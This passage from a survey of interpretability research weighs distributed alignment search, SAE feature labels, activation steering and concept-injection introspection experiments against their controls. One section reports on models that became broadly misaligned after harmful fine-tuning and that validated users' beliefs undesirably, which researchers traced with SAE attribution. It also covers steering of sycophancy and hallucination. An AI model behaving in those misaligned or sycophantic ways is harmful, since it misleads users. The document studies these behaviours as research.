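The calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues point out that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector, and say this would make the loss larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss completely, and the output is 5. But the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one line in this network's hidden space affects the output and the connected part of either direction lies along it. The test therefore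 can't distinguish the two directions here, which still supports the objection that the test doesn't define an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions of an MLP's hidden activations affect its output.

Wu and colleagues also dispute three parts of the experimental evidence:

- **The measure.** The patch in the MLP produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, in a model that gets about 92% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.
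- **The activation plots.** Makelov and colleagues partly relied on how clearly the two kinds of sentence separated along each part of the direction. Wu and colleagues object that a part can separate the sentences well and still have little causal effect.
- **The training on facts.** Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that this invites overfitting and shows only that a patch can make the model return the source's answer, which is an uninteresting algorithm.

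The first objection is partly right. Anyone who judged the MLP direction by IIA would have rejected it and so would not have been misled. But the 0.505 example is unlike the IOI task, where the logit difference averages about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce that ratio to about 6, which is a large change even if the right name stays ahead. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

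The objection to the plots is sound but affects only supporting evidence, because the figures of 46.7%, 13.5% and −8% all come from interventions. The objection to the factual experiment limits what that experiment shows about DAS, which researchers normally train on many examples and test on others. This objection matters less for the comparison with ROME, because ROME also writes in one fact at a time.

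### Facts and the meaning of "illusion"

The two groups disagree about some questions that more experiments could answer. One is whether layer 8's MLP contains anything relevant to the order of the names, and another is how often DAS would return a misleading direction that also scored well on new examples.

Other experiments might not settle the dispute over the word "illusion". In the two-dimensional example, let p be the activation's projection on (1, 1)/√2 and q its projection on (1, −1)/√2. The second coordinate, which sets the output, equals (p − q)/√2. On normal inputs p and q are equal, so their contributions cancel. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes p but not q, so they no longer cancel. Two descriptions fit every number in the example. One researcher can say that the patch activated a dormant coordinate, while another can say that the activation always contained two signals about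 the feature, each able to change the output, and that the patch separated them.

Makelov and colleagues discuss the second description and admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, which they would need to call another one illusory. They consider cancelling signals less likely in real models because effective directions appear even with random MLP weights, and because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. They also expect such a direction in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They assume that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, and concede that calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if researchers may freely mix activations from different components.

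Wu and colleagues use a different standard, under which an algorithm explains a model to the extent that it predicts what the model does under a stated set of interventions. By their standard, finding a direction that predictably controls the model's behavior is a discovery about the model, even if the pathway through that direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. They also accept that several algorithms can pass the same intervention tests, and that their framework can't show that an algorithm and a network have the same structure.

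Researchers can therefore use the MLP direction to change GPT-2 small's output. But to explain why the model normally chooses "Mary" over "John", they need evidence that the direction is active and affects the output in an unpatched run, and the result of the whole-activation patch is evidence against this.

### Alignment maps that fit untrained models

DAS uses only rotations of the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map between a network and an algorithm can instead be any reversible function, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. Their other main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some activation in every layer can produce each possible output.

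They then replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network. Their algorithm for the IOI task had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With the reversible network, they reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

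These scores can't describe a mechanism the models learned. A random network still passes on information about the names, so a flexible map can compute the answer itself and insert an activation that produces it. The map supplies the connection between the feature and the output, much as the patch does in the two-dimensional example.

The result is weaker evidence against ordinary DAS. The theorem doesn't cover rotations, and the scores of rotation maps roughly followed the model's ability, coming close to 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to trust linear maps, but that they can't justify the inclination formally. But rotation maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. The flexible maps failed when the training and test prompts used different names. This fits Wu and colleagues' complaint about training on one pair of facts, since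 a high score on familiar material is weak evidence that the researcher has found a general mechanism.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) address the same problem from the perspective of DAS's developers. Philosophers had long worried that if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system performs a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask which mappings should count, and warn that lax rules could allow too many claims about what a system represents. They suggest approaching the question through generalization and prediction.

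Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, so gender doesn't control the verb.

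A patch can make a neuron seem to affect the verb when it doesn't. Suppose a gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The base "The man" is (−3, −1) and the source "The woman" is (3, −1). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 adds (3, 3) to the base and gives (0, 2), so the model now prefers "are" to "is".

In this example, the coordinate that controls the verb is active in normal use, not dormant. The example also avoids much of the argument about wording, because the model is built so that it never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", which makes the supposed mechanism false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS finds comparable features in real language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a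 high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model.

### How each side's claim now reads

Neither group withdrew its claim, and they seem to have worked closely together throughout. Makelov, Lange and Nanda thanked Atticus Geiger, a DAS developer who co-wrote the reply, for helping to write parts of their paper. The version published at ICLR 2024, which Sutter and colleagues cite, lists him as a co-author and still has "illusion" in its title.

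In its strongest form, the critics' claim is that a patch along a trained direction can produce the predicted output without showing that the unpatched model uses that direction. The IOI experiments support this claim, and *Parasite Features* extends it to cases with no dormant coordinate. The evidence doesn't justify treating every direction with a large disconnected part as spurious, and it doesn't show how often DAS would mislead researchers who train it on varied data and require a high IIA. Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to search in the residual stream and to check a direction by means other than its effect on the output, and this advice doesn't depend on how one defines an illusion.

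The defenders can still say that an algorithm predicts a model's behaviour under the interventions they tested, and a high score on new names and sentences strengthens that claim. They need separate evidence to claim that the model represents the variable at that place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same distinction formally: a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable.

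A careful researcher could report that patching one direction in layer 8's MLP in GPT-2 small cuts the logit difference by nearly half but rarely changes the answer. It is not established that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names, and the results from the whole-activation patch and the random weights make that unlikely.

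## Which claims about features and steering directions did not survive their controls?

SAE features, unlike DAS directions, usually come with a readable label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers often support such a label by observing that the feature is active on text about a concept, then amplifying the feature and finding that the model talks about that concept. They conclude that the feature represents the concept and causes the model to express it.

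A feature's label may be wrong, because the texts that activate the feature can share something other than the named concept, such as a string of letters. The steering effect may not be specific to that feature, because amplifying another one might change the output just as much. The edit may also have damaged the model's general ability, which a researcher who measures only one behaviour can mistake for control over that behaviour.

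### Labels that fit only part of the evidence

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic claimed that SAEs find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that researchers can steer the model with these features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had labeled the features without testing how they affect the output.

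The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences came closer to the topic. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

Other labels also failed. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and prompted the model with a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Both tests suggest that the feature responds to and promotes the letters "coff", so its label is wrong even though it has a causal effect. A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another, supposedly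 about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Labels also distinguished poorly between similar features. Layer 18 had five features with "coffee" in their labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to match each label. Only two of the five features scored highest on the set chosen for their own label. We would expect about one by chance.

The evidence that steering is erratic is weaker. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced "coffee" at strength 5, "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and faulty syntax at 8. But the researchers sampled all the outputs with a single random seed, so almost any small perturbation might have changed "baseball" to "soccer". Steering with random directions of the same length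 would show how often that happens.

Ronge and colleagues selected their examples and don't estimate how common the failures are. Their results support the narrower claim that some SAE features have labels that match both what activates them and what they do to the output, but these features can't be identified from their labels alone.

### Claimed reasoning features

Labels are even harder to justify when they name something as abstract as reasoning. Several research groups had looked for "reasoning features" by finding features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also contain many stock words, such as "wait" and "let's". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these words alone could activate the features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer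 and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity between the two kinds of text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active.

This range includes small effects. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, with mathematics problems as the reasoning text, 45 of the 100 features responded, but only 23 showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response relative to the unaltered text. Some of the weaker responses may therefore come from the number of attempts, or from the disruption any out-of-place word would cause. Inserting unrelated words in the same positions would measure that disruption.

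Ma and colleagues then used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and reworded reasoning text to keep the feature inactive. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its highest level on the original reasoning samples. Reworded reasoning text counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. None of the 248 features met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

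That search may be too demanding. Even the generally reliable coffee feature in Llama 3.1 missed "ristretto" and "crema", so it might fail too. Running a feature with an accepted meaning through the same search would be a useful positive control. The results are good evidence that none of the tested features tracks reasoning regardless of wording, but they don't show that the models lack any representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues say explicitly that it could be spread across many features.

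They also explain why an SAE might favour stock words. SAE training penalizes the total activity of the features, which discourages the dictionary from using many small values. In their simplified model, a cue such as "wait" lies along one direction with strength a, while the rest of the reasoning has overall strength b and is spread over n directions. The penalty λ reduces the size of each value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The expected share of the spread-out part's squared length that survives is at most

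2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose a and b are both 1, n is 100 and λ is 0.5. Each value in the spread-out part is typically about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. Here u is 2.5, so at most 1.4% of the squared length survives. The cue's value falls only from 1 to 0.75, which preserves 56% of its squared length. The model assumes an ideal dictionary and leaves out how a real SAE learns one, so Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their tests.

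They also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top-ranked features. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls the benchmark changes minimal, but the first two drops are large. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a lower score suggests that steering disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. Without a random direction for comparison, we can't tell whether the features matter for reasoning or whether steering in any direction at the same strength would do similar damage.

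### Features that predict a behaviour without controlling it

Choosing features by how active they are can also miss the ones with the most influence. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, revisited a method that their team at OpenAI had used to study misaligned models. The earlier method compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, selected the features whose activity had changed most, and steered with those. The new one scores each feature by its estimated effect on the probability of a response:

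attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the current activation, ā is the average activation, and g is the rate at which the model's error on the response changes with the activation. A feature that is 5 units above average and reduces the error by 0.01 per unit scores 0.05. A feature that is only 1 unit above average but reduces the error by 0.2 per unit scores 0.20, so it matters four times as much despite being less active.

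The researchers applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They steered with each of the top 100 features from each method, and with random features to estimate the effect expected by chance. More of the features chosen by attribution could change how misaligned the model was, and their average effect was larger. Attribution is only an approximation, so the steering test provides separate evidence.

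The top feature was not specific to misalignment. It produced the largest increase in misalignment (53%) in the first model and the largest increase in undesirable validation of users' beliefs (40%) in a second. The feature was most active on political argument, but amplifying it produced aggressive and incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it "provocative". If they had studied only the first model, they might reasonably have called it a misalignment feature.

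Features that predict mistakes raise a similar problem. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. They found features whose activity predicted wrong answers and screened out those that depended heavily on the option letters, the prompt template, the order of the answers or the content of the text. They then edited the remaining features one at a time and compared them with random features that were also active on the test questions.

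Editing the selected features within the question or the answer options changed the gap between the right answer's logit and the strongest wrong answer's by more than editing the random features did. It also corrected more wrong answers, but edits rarely changed the answer at all. The direction of the effect wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the options or changed the prompt without changing its meaning. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism behind the errors.

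They also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding hallucination features, and report that 95.5% of the features it used failed their screen. That rate is high, but not as bad as it sounds, because it should be compared with the failure rate of all features. The screen gives each feature four scores, each a percentile among the tested features, and the cutoff for their own shortlist was 0.80. A fifth of all features therefore exceed the cutoff on any given score. If the four scores were independent, about 59% would exceed it on at least one (1 − 0.8⁴).

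### Effects that beat random controls for the wrong reason

A steering claim can pass a random control and still be wrong about what the steering changed. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) reports tests of an SAE feature in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Given one random entity of each kind, the feature ranks them correctly 81.4% of the time. Vicentino wanted to know whether such features could reduce hallucination by making the model better at judging when to refuse.

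Steering with the single feature had no effect on this. Ablating the top 200 features did, and the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of random sets of 200. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. For known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. Responses that were neither correct nor wrong therefore fell from 30% to 23%. If most of those were refusals, a measure that counted only refusals would have shown fewer refusals about known entities, which looks like an improvement.

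The random control showed that these 200 features mattered more than 200 chosen at random, but it couldn't show whether the change was useful. Vicentino withdraws the calibration reading and concludes that the ablation identified a "hallucination-induction circuit", but that conclusion isn't established either. Ablating features that the model needs for many tasks could also produce more wrong answers. Comparison feature sets matched on general importance would help to tell these explanations apart.

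The threshold for counting an answer as positive can create a similar illusion. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve three models' detection of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers a model by adding a difference between average activations. One vector came from statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without it. A third, meant as a control, came from "yes" and "no" phrasing unrelated to disease.

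They measured F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. They calculated it first at a fixed threshold of 0.5, then at a threshold chosen for each condition using a separate set of images.

| Steering vector | MedGemma, fixed threshold | MedGemma, chosen threshold | CheXOne, chosen threshold | NV-Reason, chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
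| None | 0.576 | 0.891 | 0.853 | 0.769 |
| Pneumonia statements | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Pneumonia images | 0.859 | 0.899 | 0.852 | 0.873 |
| "Yes" or "no" phrasing | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.807 | 0.798 |

At the fixed threshold, all three vectors seemed to improve MedGemma greatly, and the one unrelated to disease seemed to improve it most. Choosing a better threshold achieved about the same result without steering. Farina and colleagues also steered with 20 random vectors per condition. At the fixed threshold, all three CheXOne vectors and two of MedGemma's fell within or near the range of the random ones. MedGemma's vector from pneumonia statements did better than the random ones, so its effect on the model's scores was specific, but it did not improve diagnosis once each condition had its own threshold.

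NV-Reason's gains from steering survived the change of threshold, but its starting point was very poor. Of the 624 test images, 390 showed pneumonia, so answering "yes" to every image would score 0.7692, which is exactly what NV-Reason scored without steering. The "yes" or "no" vector also produced a statistically clear gain, about 30% as large as the gains from the two disease vectors. On a threshold-independent measure of how well the scores rank the images, the "yes" or "no" vector (0.886) did better than the vector from pneumonia images (0.864) but worse than the one from pneumonia statements (0.916). The claim that steering improved NV-Reason's classification on this test therefore holds, and Farina and colleagues limit their positive finding to this model. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from information about pneumonia, especially for the vector built from images.

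### A steering claim that passed

Some steering directions do pass strict controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. For each behaviour, Raj built the direction from one set of examples and chose the layer using a second. Raj then chose the strongest useful steering that lowered accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, fixed each setting, and tested it on new examples.

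Three controls tested specificity: a random direction of equal length, a direction fitted on shuffled labels, and a direction matched on how much it changed the model's output on unrelated material. That change was measured by KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The third control matters because two vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts. CAA did substantially better than all three. Raj also scored answers by their meaning instead of by a fixed letter, which avoids the most obvious form of the problem that Gao and colleagues found when they swapped the answer letters.

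The effects on behaviour carried over well to new examples, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between gains on the original and new sets. Preserving the model's general ability was harder. A setting survived if its gain was clearly above zero and even a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy loss stayed within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of settings survived, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

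The low figure at 1 point is partly due to the size of the test. Suppose steering changes 5% of the results on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but because of the uncertainty, the pessimistic estimate is a loss of about 1 point. An intervention that does no damage could therefore easily fail. Raj had also picked settings that looked safe on the first set of questions, and some of those would have looked safe by luck.

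The controls support the claim that the learned directions have effects that equally large or equally disruptive edits don't. They don't show how the directions work, and other directions might produce the same behaviour in a different way. Staying within the limit also doesn't guarantee safety in general. Raj found that some of the settings still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks and that their effects carried over unevenly to free-form answers.

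### A model that restarts its answer

The first version of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes unexpectedly restarted its answer while being steered. The team asked the model everyday questions while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, the model explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while the steering was still on. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Four smaller models restarted at most 1.2% of the time under steering.

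The researchers looked for the cause by pairing prompts with either their own answers or answers to other prompts. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two, and called them "off-topic detectors". Ablating all 26 lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% relative drop, and the share of improved answers from 3.8% to 2.8%. The ablation barely affected the quality of the first attempt. When the researchers instead ablated random features matched for frequency and strength of activity, the share of improved answers rose slightly, to 4.2%.

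The causal claim about the 26 features therefore passed a good specificity control, though the researchers had used the same 38 prompts to find the features and to test them. The features' name had weaker support, because only about half of them were more active on off-topic answers. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledged that the features might serve a broader role. Even so, they presented the ablation in the abstract as causal evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits", and in the discussion they attributed the restarts to the model detecting that its activations had departed from an expected pattern.

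A simpler explanation for the restarts is that a language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so it may restart because those words are plainly off topic. One way to test this is to put off-topic text at the start of an unsteered model's answer. If the model restarts, it doesn't need to monitor its activations to do so.

The researchers now accept much of this explanation. According to the plain-language summary on the ICML 2026 page for *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, their experiments suggest that the model often visibly restarts because it reads its own off-topic text. They add that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain how the model then stays on topic. This narrows the claim about what starts the correction and leaves a smaller effect to attribute to internal processes.

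McKenzie and colleagues still report the 25% reduction from ablation on their project page, which notes that ICML accepted the paper. They also still describe all 26 features as ones that "fire during off-topic content", although their February data showed the expected pattern in only about half.

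## How have claims about model introspection changed under controls?

McKenzie and colleagues had to ask whether a steered model restarts its answer because of its activations or because it has read its own off-topic words. The same ambiguity affects any experiment in which a model describes its internal state. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tried to remove it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic announced on 29 October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. He used steering to put a known "thought" into a model and asked the model whether it detected one. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models and added controls that narrow what the answers can show.

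### Concept injection

Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" He added the vector to the residual stream from just before this question until the end of its answer.

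Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. That influence can't pass through the model's earlier output, so inferring the state by rereading its own words doesn't count. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before describing it. If a researcher steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" only because steering has made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked a yes-or-no question first, since making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

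Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without injection. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, but not 20%. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, had detection rates no higher than their false-positive rates.

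In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended if he had injected a vector for "bread" into its activations beforehand. Injecting the same vector after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer about its intent therefore depends on its earlier activations, though the injection may just have made "bread" seem a plausible reply.

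Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and said its mechanism might be shallow and narrow. He warned that models might be making up the details, such as emotional reactions to the injection, and made no claim about subjective experience. In the web version's abstract, he wrote that models have "some functional awareness of their own internal states". He changed this to "functional introspective awareness" in the version posted in January, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). The new wording ties the claim more closely to his definition, whose fourth criterion he had not tested directly.

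### Does injection just produce more "yes" answers?

Steering might make a model answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. He also considered that steering might make a model claim to detect a thought only because the claim lets it mention the injected concept. To test this, he invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate.

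With the vaguer question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised Opus 4.1's share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. Most of the extra "yes" answers therefore gave no sign that the model had detected the injected concept.

The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* objected that Lindsey hadn't shown the data from his control questions. It described steering Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, and several smaller Qwen and Llama models, then asking either about an injected thought or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" The steered models sometimes answered "yes" to both. The logit difference in favour of "yes" also rose similarly for both questions as the steering grew stronger.

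Counting "yes" answers can make a general shift toward "yes" look like an effect specific to introspection. Suppose the logit difference between "yes" and "no" starts at −4 for a question about the model's thoughts and at −8 for a question about a sum, and steering adds 5 to both. The difference for the question about thoughts becomes +1, so the model says "yes" about 73% of the time. The difference for the sum becomes −3, so it says "yes" about 5% of the time. A researcher who counted answers would find a large effect on introspection and almost none on arithmetic, although steering raised both logit differences by the same amount.

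One commenter replied that the post addressed only one of Lindsey's experiments, and not the best one. The commenter also pointed to positive results with controls on another open model. Another commenter repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using Lindsey's method to make the vectors. Responses to the two questions differed clearly for "sandwich" but much less so for "water", and clear differences were more common in the larger model. This commenter found no consistent difference in mechanism between the clear and unclear cases. General confusion is therefore a good explanation for the results from the small models in the post, but probably not for every concept in larger models.

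*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the comparison that the post's author had asked for, using Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no". On the question about thoughts, it raised that ratio in the middle layers, even when the model ultimately answered "no". A general bias towards "yes" can't explain these opposite effects. The main text puts the increase at 10 to 1,000 times, but an appendix puts it at a million times or more, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

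### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, in over 87,000 trials. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in up to 53.9% of trials and Llama in up to 31.7%, both with injection at layer 30. They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Without injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

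The researchers then kept the wording of the experiment but changed what they claimed to be doing. In one version, they told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands. In another, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said "yes" to the first in 29% of trials and to the second in 16.3%. Injection therefore makes Qwen more willing to accept strange claims framed in this way, which could explain much, but not all, of the 53.9%.

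Lederman and Mahowald also showed the models a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the model in it had received an injection. The models had no evidence about this, but when they were injected themselves, at many layers they answered "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At some early layers, though, Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this gap as evidence that Qwen had "direct access" to its own state.

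They later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in equally long prompts, its rate of "yes" answers at the early layers fell to about the rate for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, called "Chat", "yes" answers became far more common. A gap between answers about Qwen and answers about another model often remained, but they now consider it too sensitive to wording to be evidence of direct access. These results also weaken their reason for trusting the early layers, which they had chosen because "yes" answers about the other model were rare there.

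The paper now claims that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Similarly, in the planted-cue study of self-explanation, copied activations moved the output by almost the same amount whichever option the cue named.

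The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem. The grading instructions counted any word related to the injected concept as correct, so "hamburger" would pass for "food". Guesses that reflected some of the concept's meaning therefore rarely appeared among the wrong ones. The large share of "apple" is still striking, but three further experiments provide better evidence:

- Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept's name before the question. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model claimed detection when they supplied the word without injecting anything.
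- They stopped steering before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or later.
- They measured when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones took about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35.

These results suggest that Qwen often names the right concept because continued steering pushes it towards that word, rather than because it recognised the concept when it detected the injection. They don't rule out that some information about the concept reaches the detection mechanism. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model's stored activations still distinguish the injected concept from others after steering stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can make a concept more likely without the model recognising it.

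Other attempts on open models have had mixed results. In May 2026, an independent researcher reported no successes in 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B and suggested that the ability might come from Anthropic's training. Weak injections never brought out the concept, and strong ones turned the text into nonsense. But the researcher tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model, at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald had found that Llama's detection rate fell to 4.3% at layer 70 and that the model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time at layer 80. The failed replication therefore shows little about the earlier layers, where the effect was strongest.

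### Can the model get the answer from its input?

Some introspection experiments don't inject anything. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two classes by measuring a model's activations along one direction, then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. They took success as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a model could succeed at an introspection task by reading the sentences. One of the activation directions separated ethical violations from acceptable behaviour, so a model could label "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" correctly by recognising a violation. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the direction, so that the classes still came from the activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The accuracy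 of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B then fell close to what they would get by always choosing the more common class.

For directions fitted without labels, a simple classifier that used only the initial word embeddings usually did as well as the models. Embedding-only classifiers also beat the models in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%, while classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the fact's subject and the false answer reached 50% and 57%.

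The classifiers show that a model could do these tasks without special access to its activations, but not that it does them that way. Shuffling the labels is a more direct test, but it also makes the task harder, because the model has to work out an arbitrary direction from a few examples. A model that could monitor its activations might still fail. Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence is insufficient, and these results don't support a stronger conclusion.

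A related objection to concept injection experiments is that a model might be reacting to anything odd about a trial, including odd text. To test this, researchers added trials with no injection but with a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X". When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected many injections and gave few false alarms on normal trials, but they also reported injections when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When "text manipulation" became a third option, neither model could reliably tell it apart from injection.

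This counts against the claim that these models can distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. But the manipulation was visible in the prompt, so a model that can't label it correctly may be having trouble with the three options themselves. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt. A useful positive control would test whether the models can identify text manipulation in this format when no trial includes an injection.

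Singh and colleagues also argue that better behavioural controls could never establish introspection in the strong sense. They want evidence of a second process that takes the model's own computation as input and can fail separately from it. Using hidden activations is not enough, because a model also does that when it classifies a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection.

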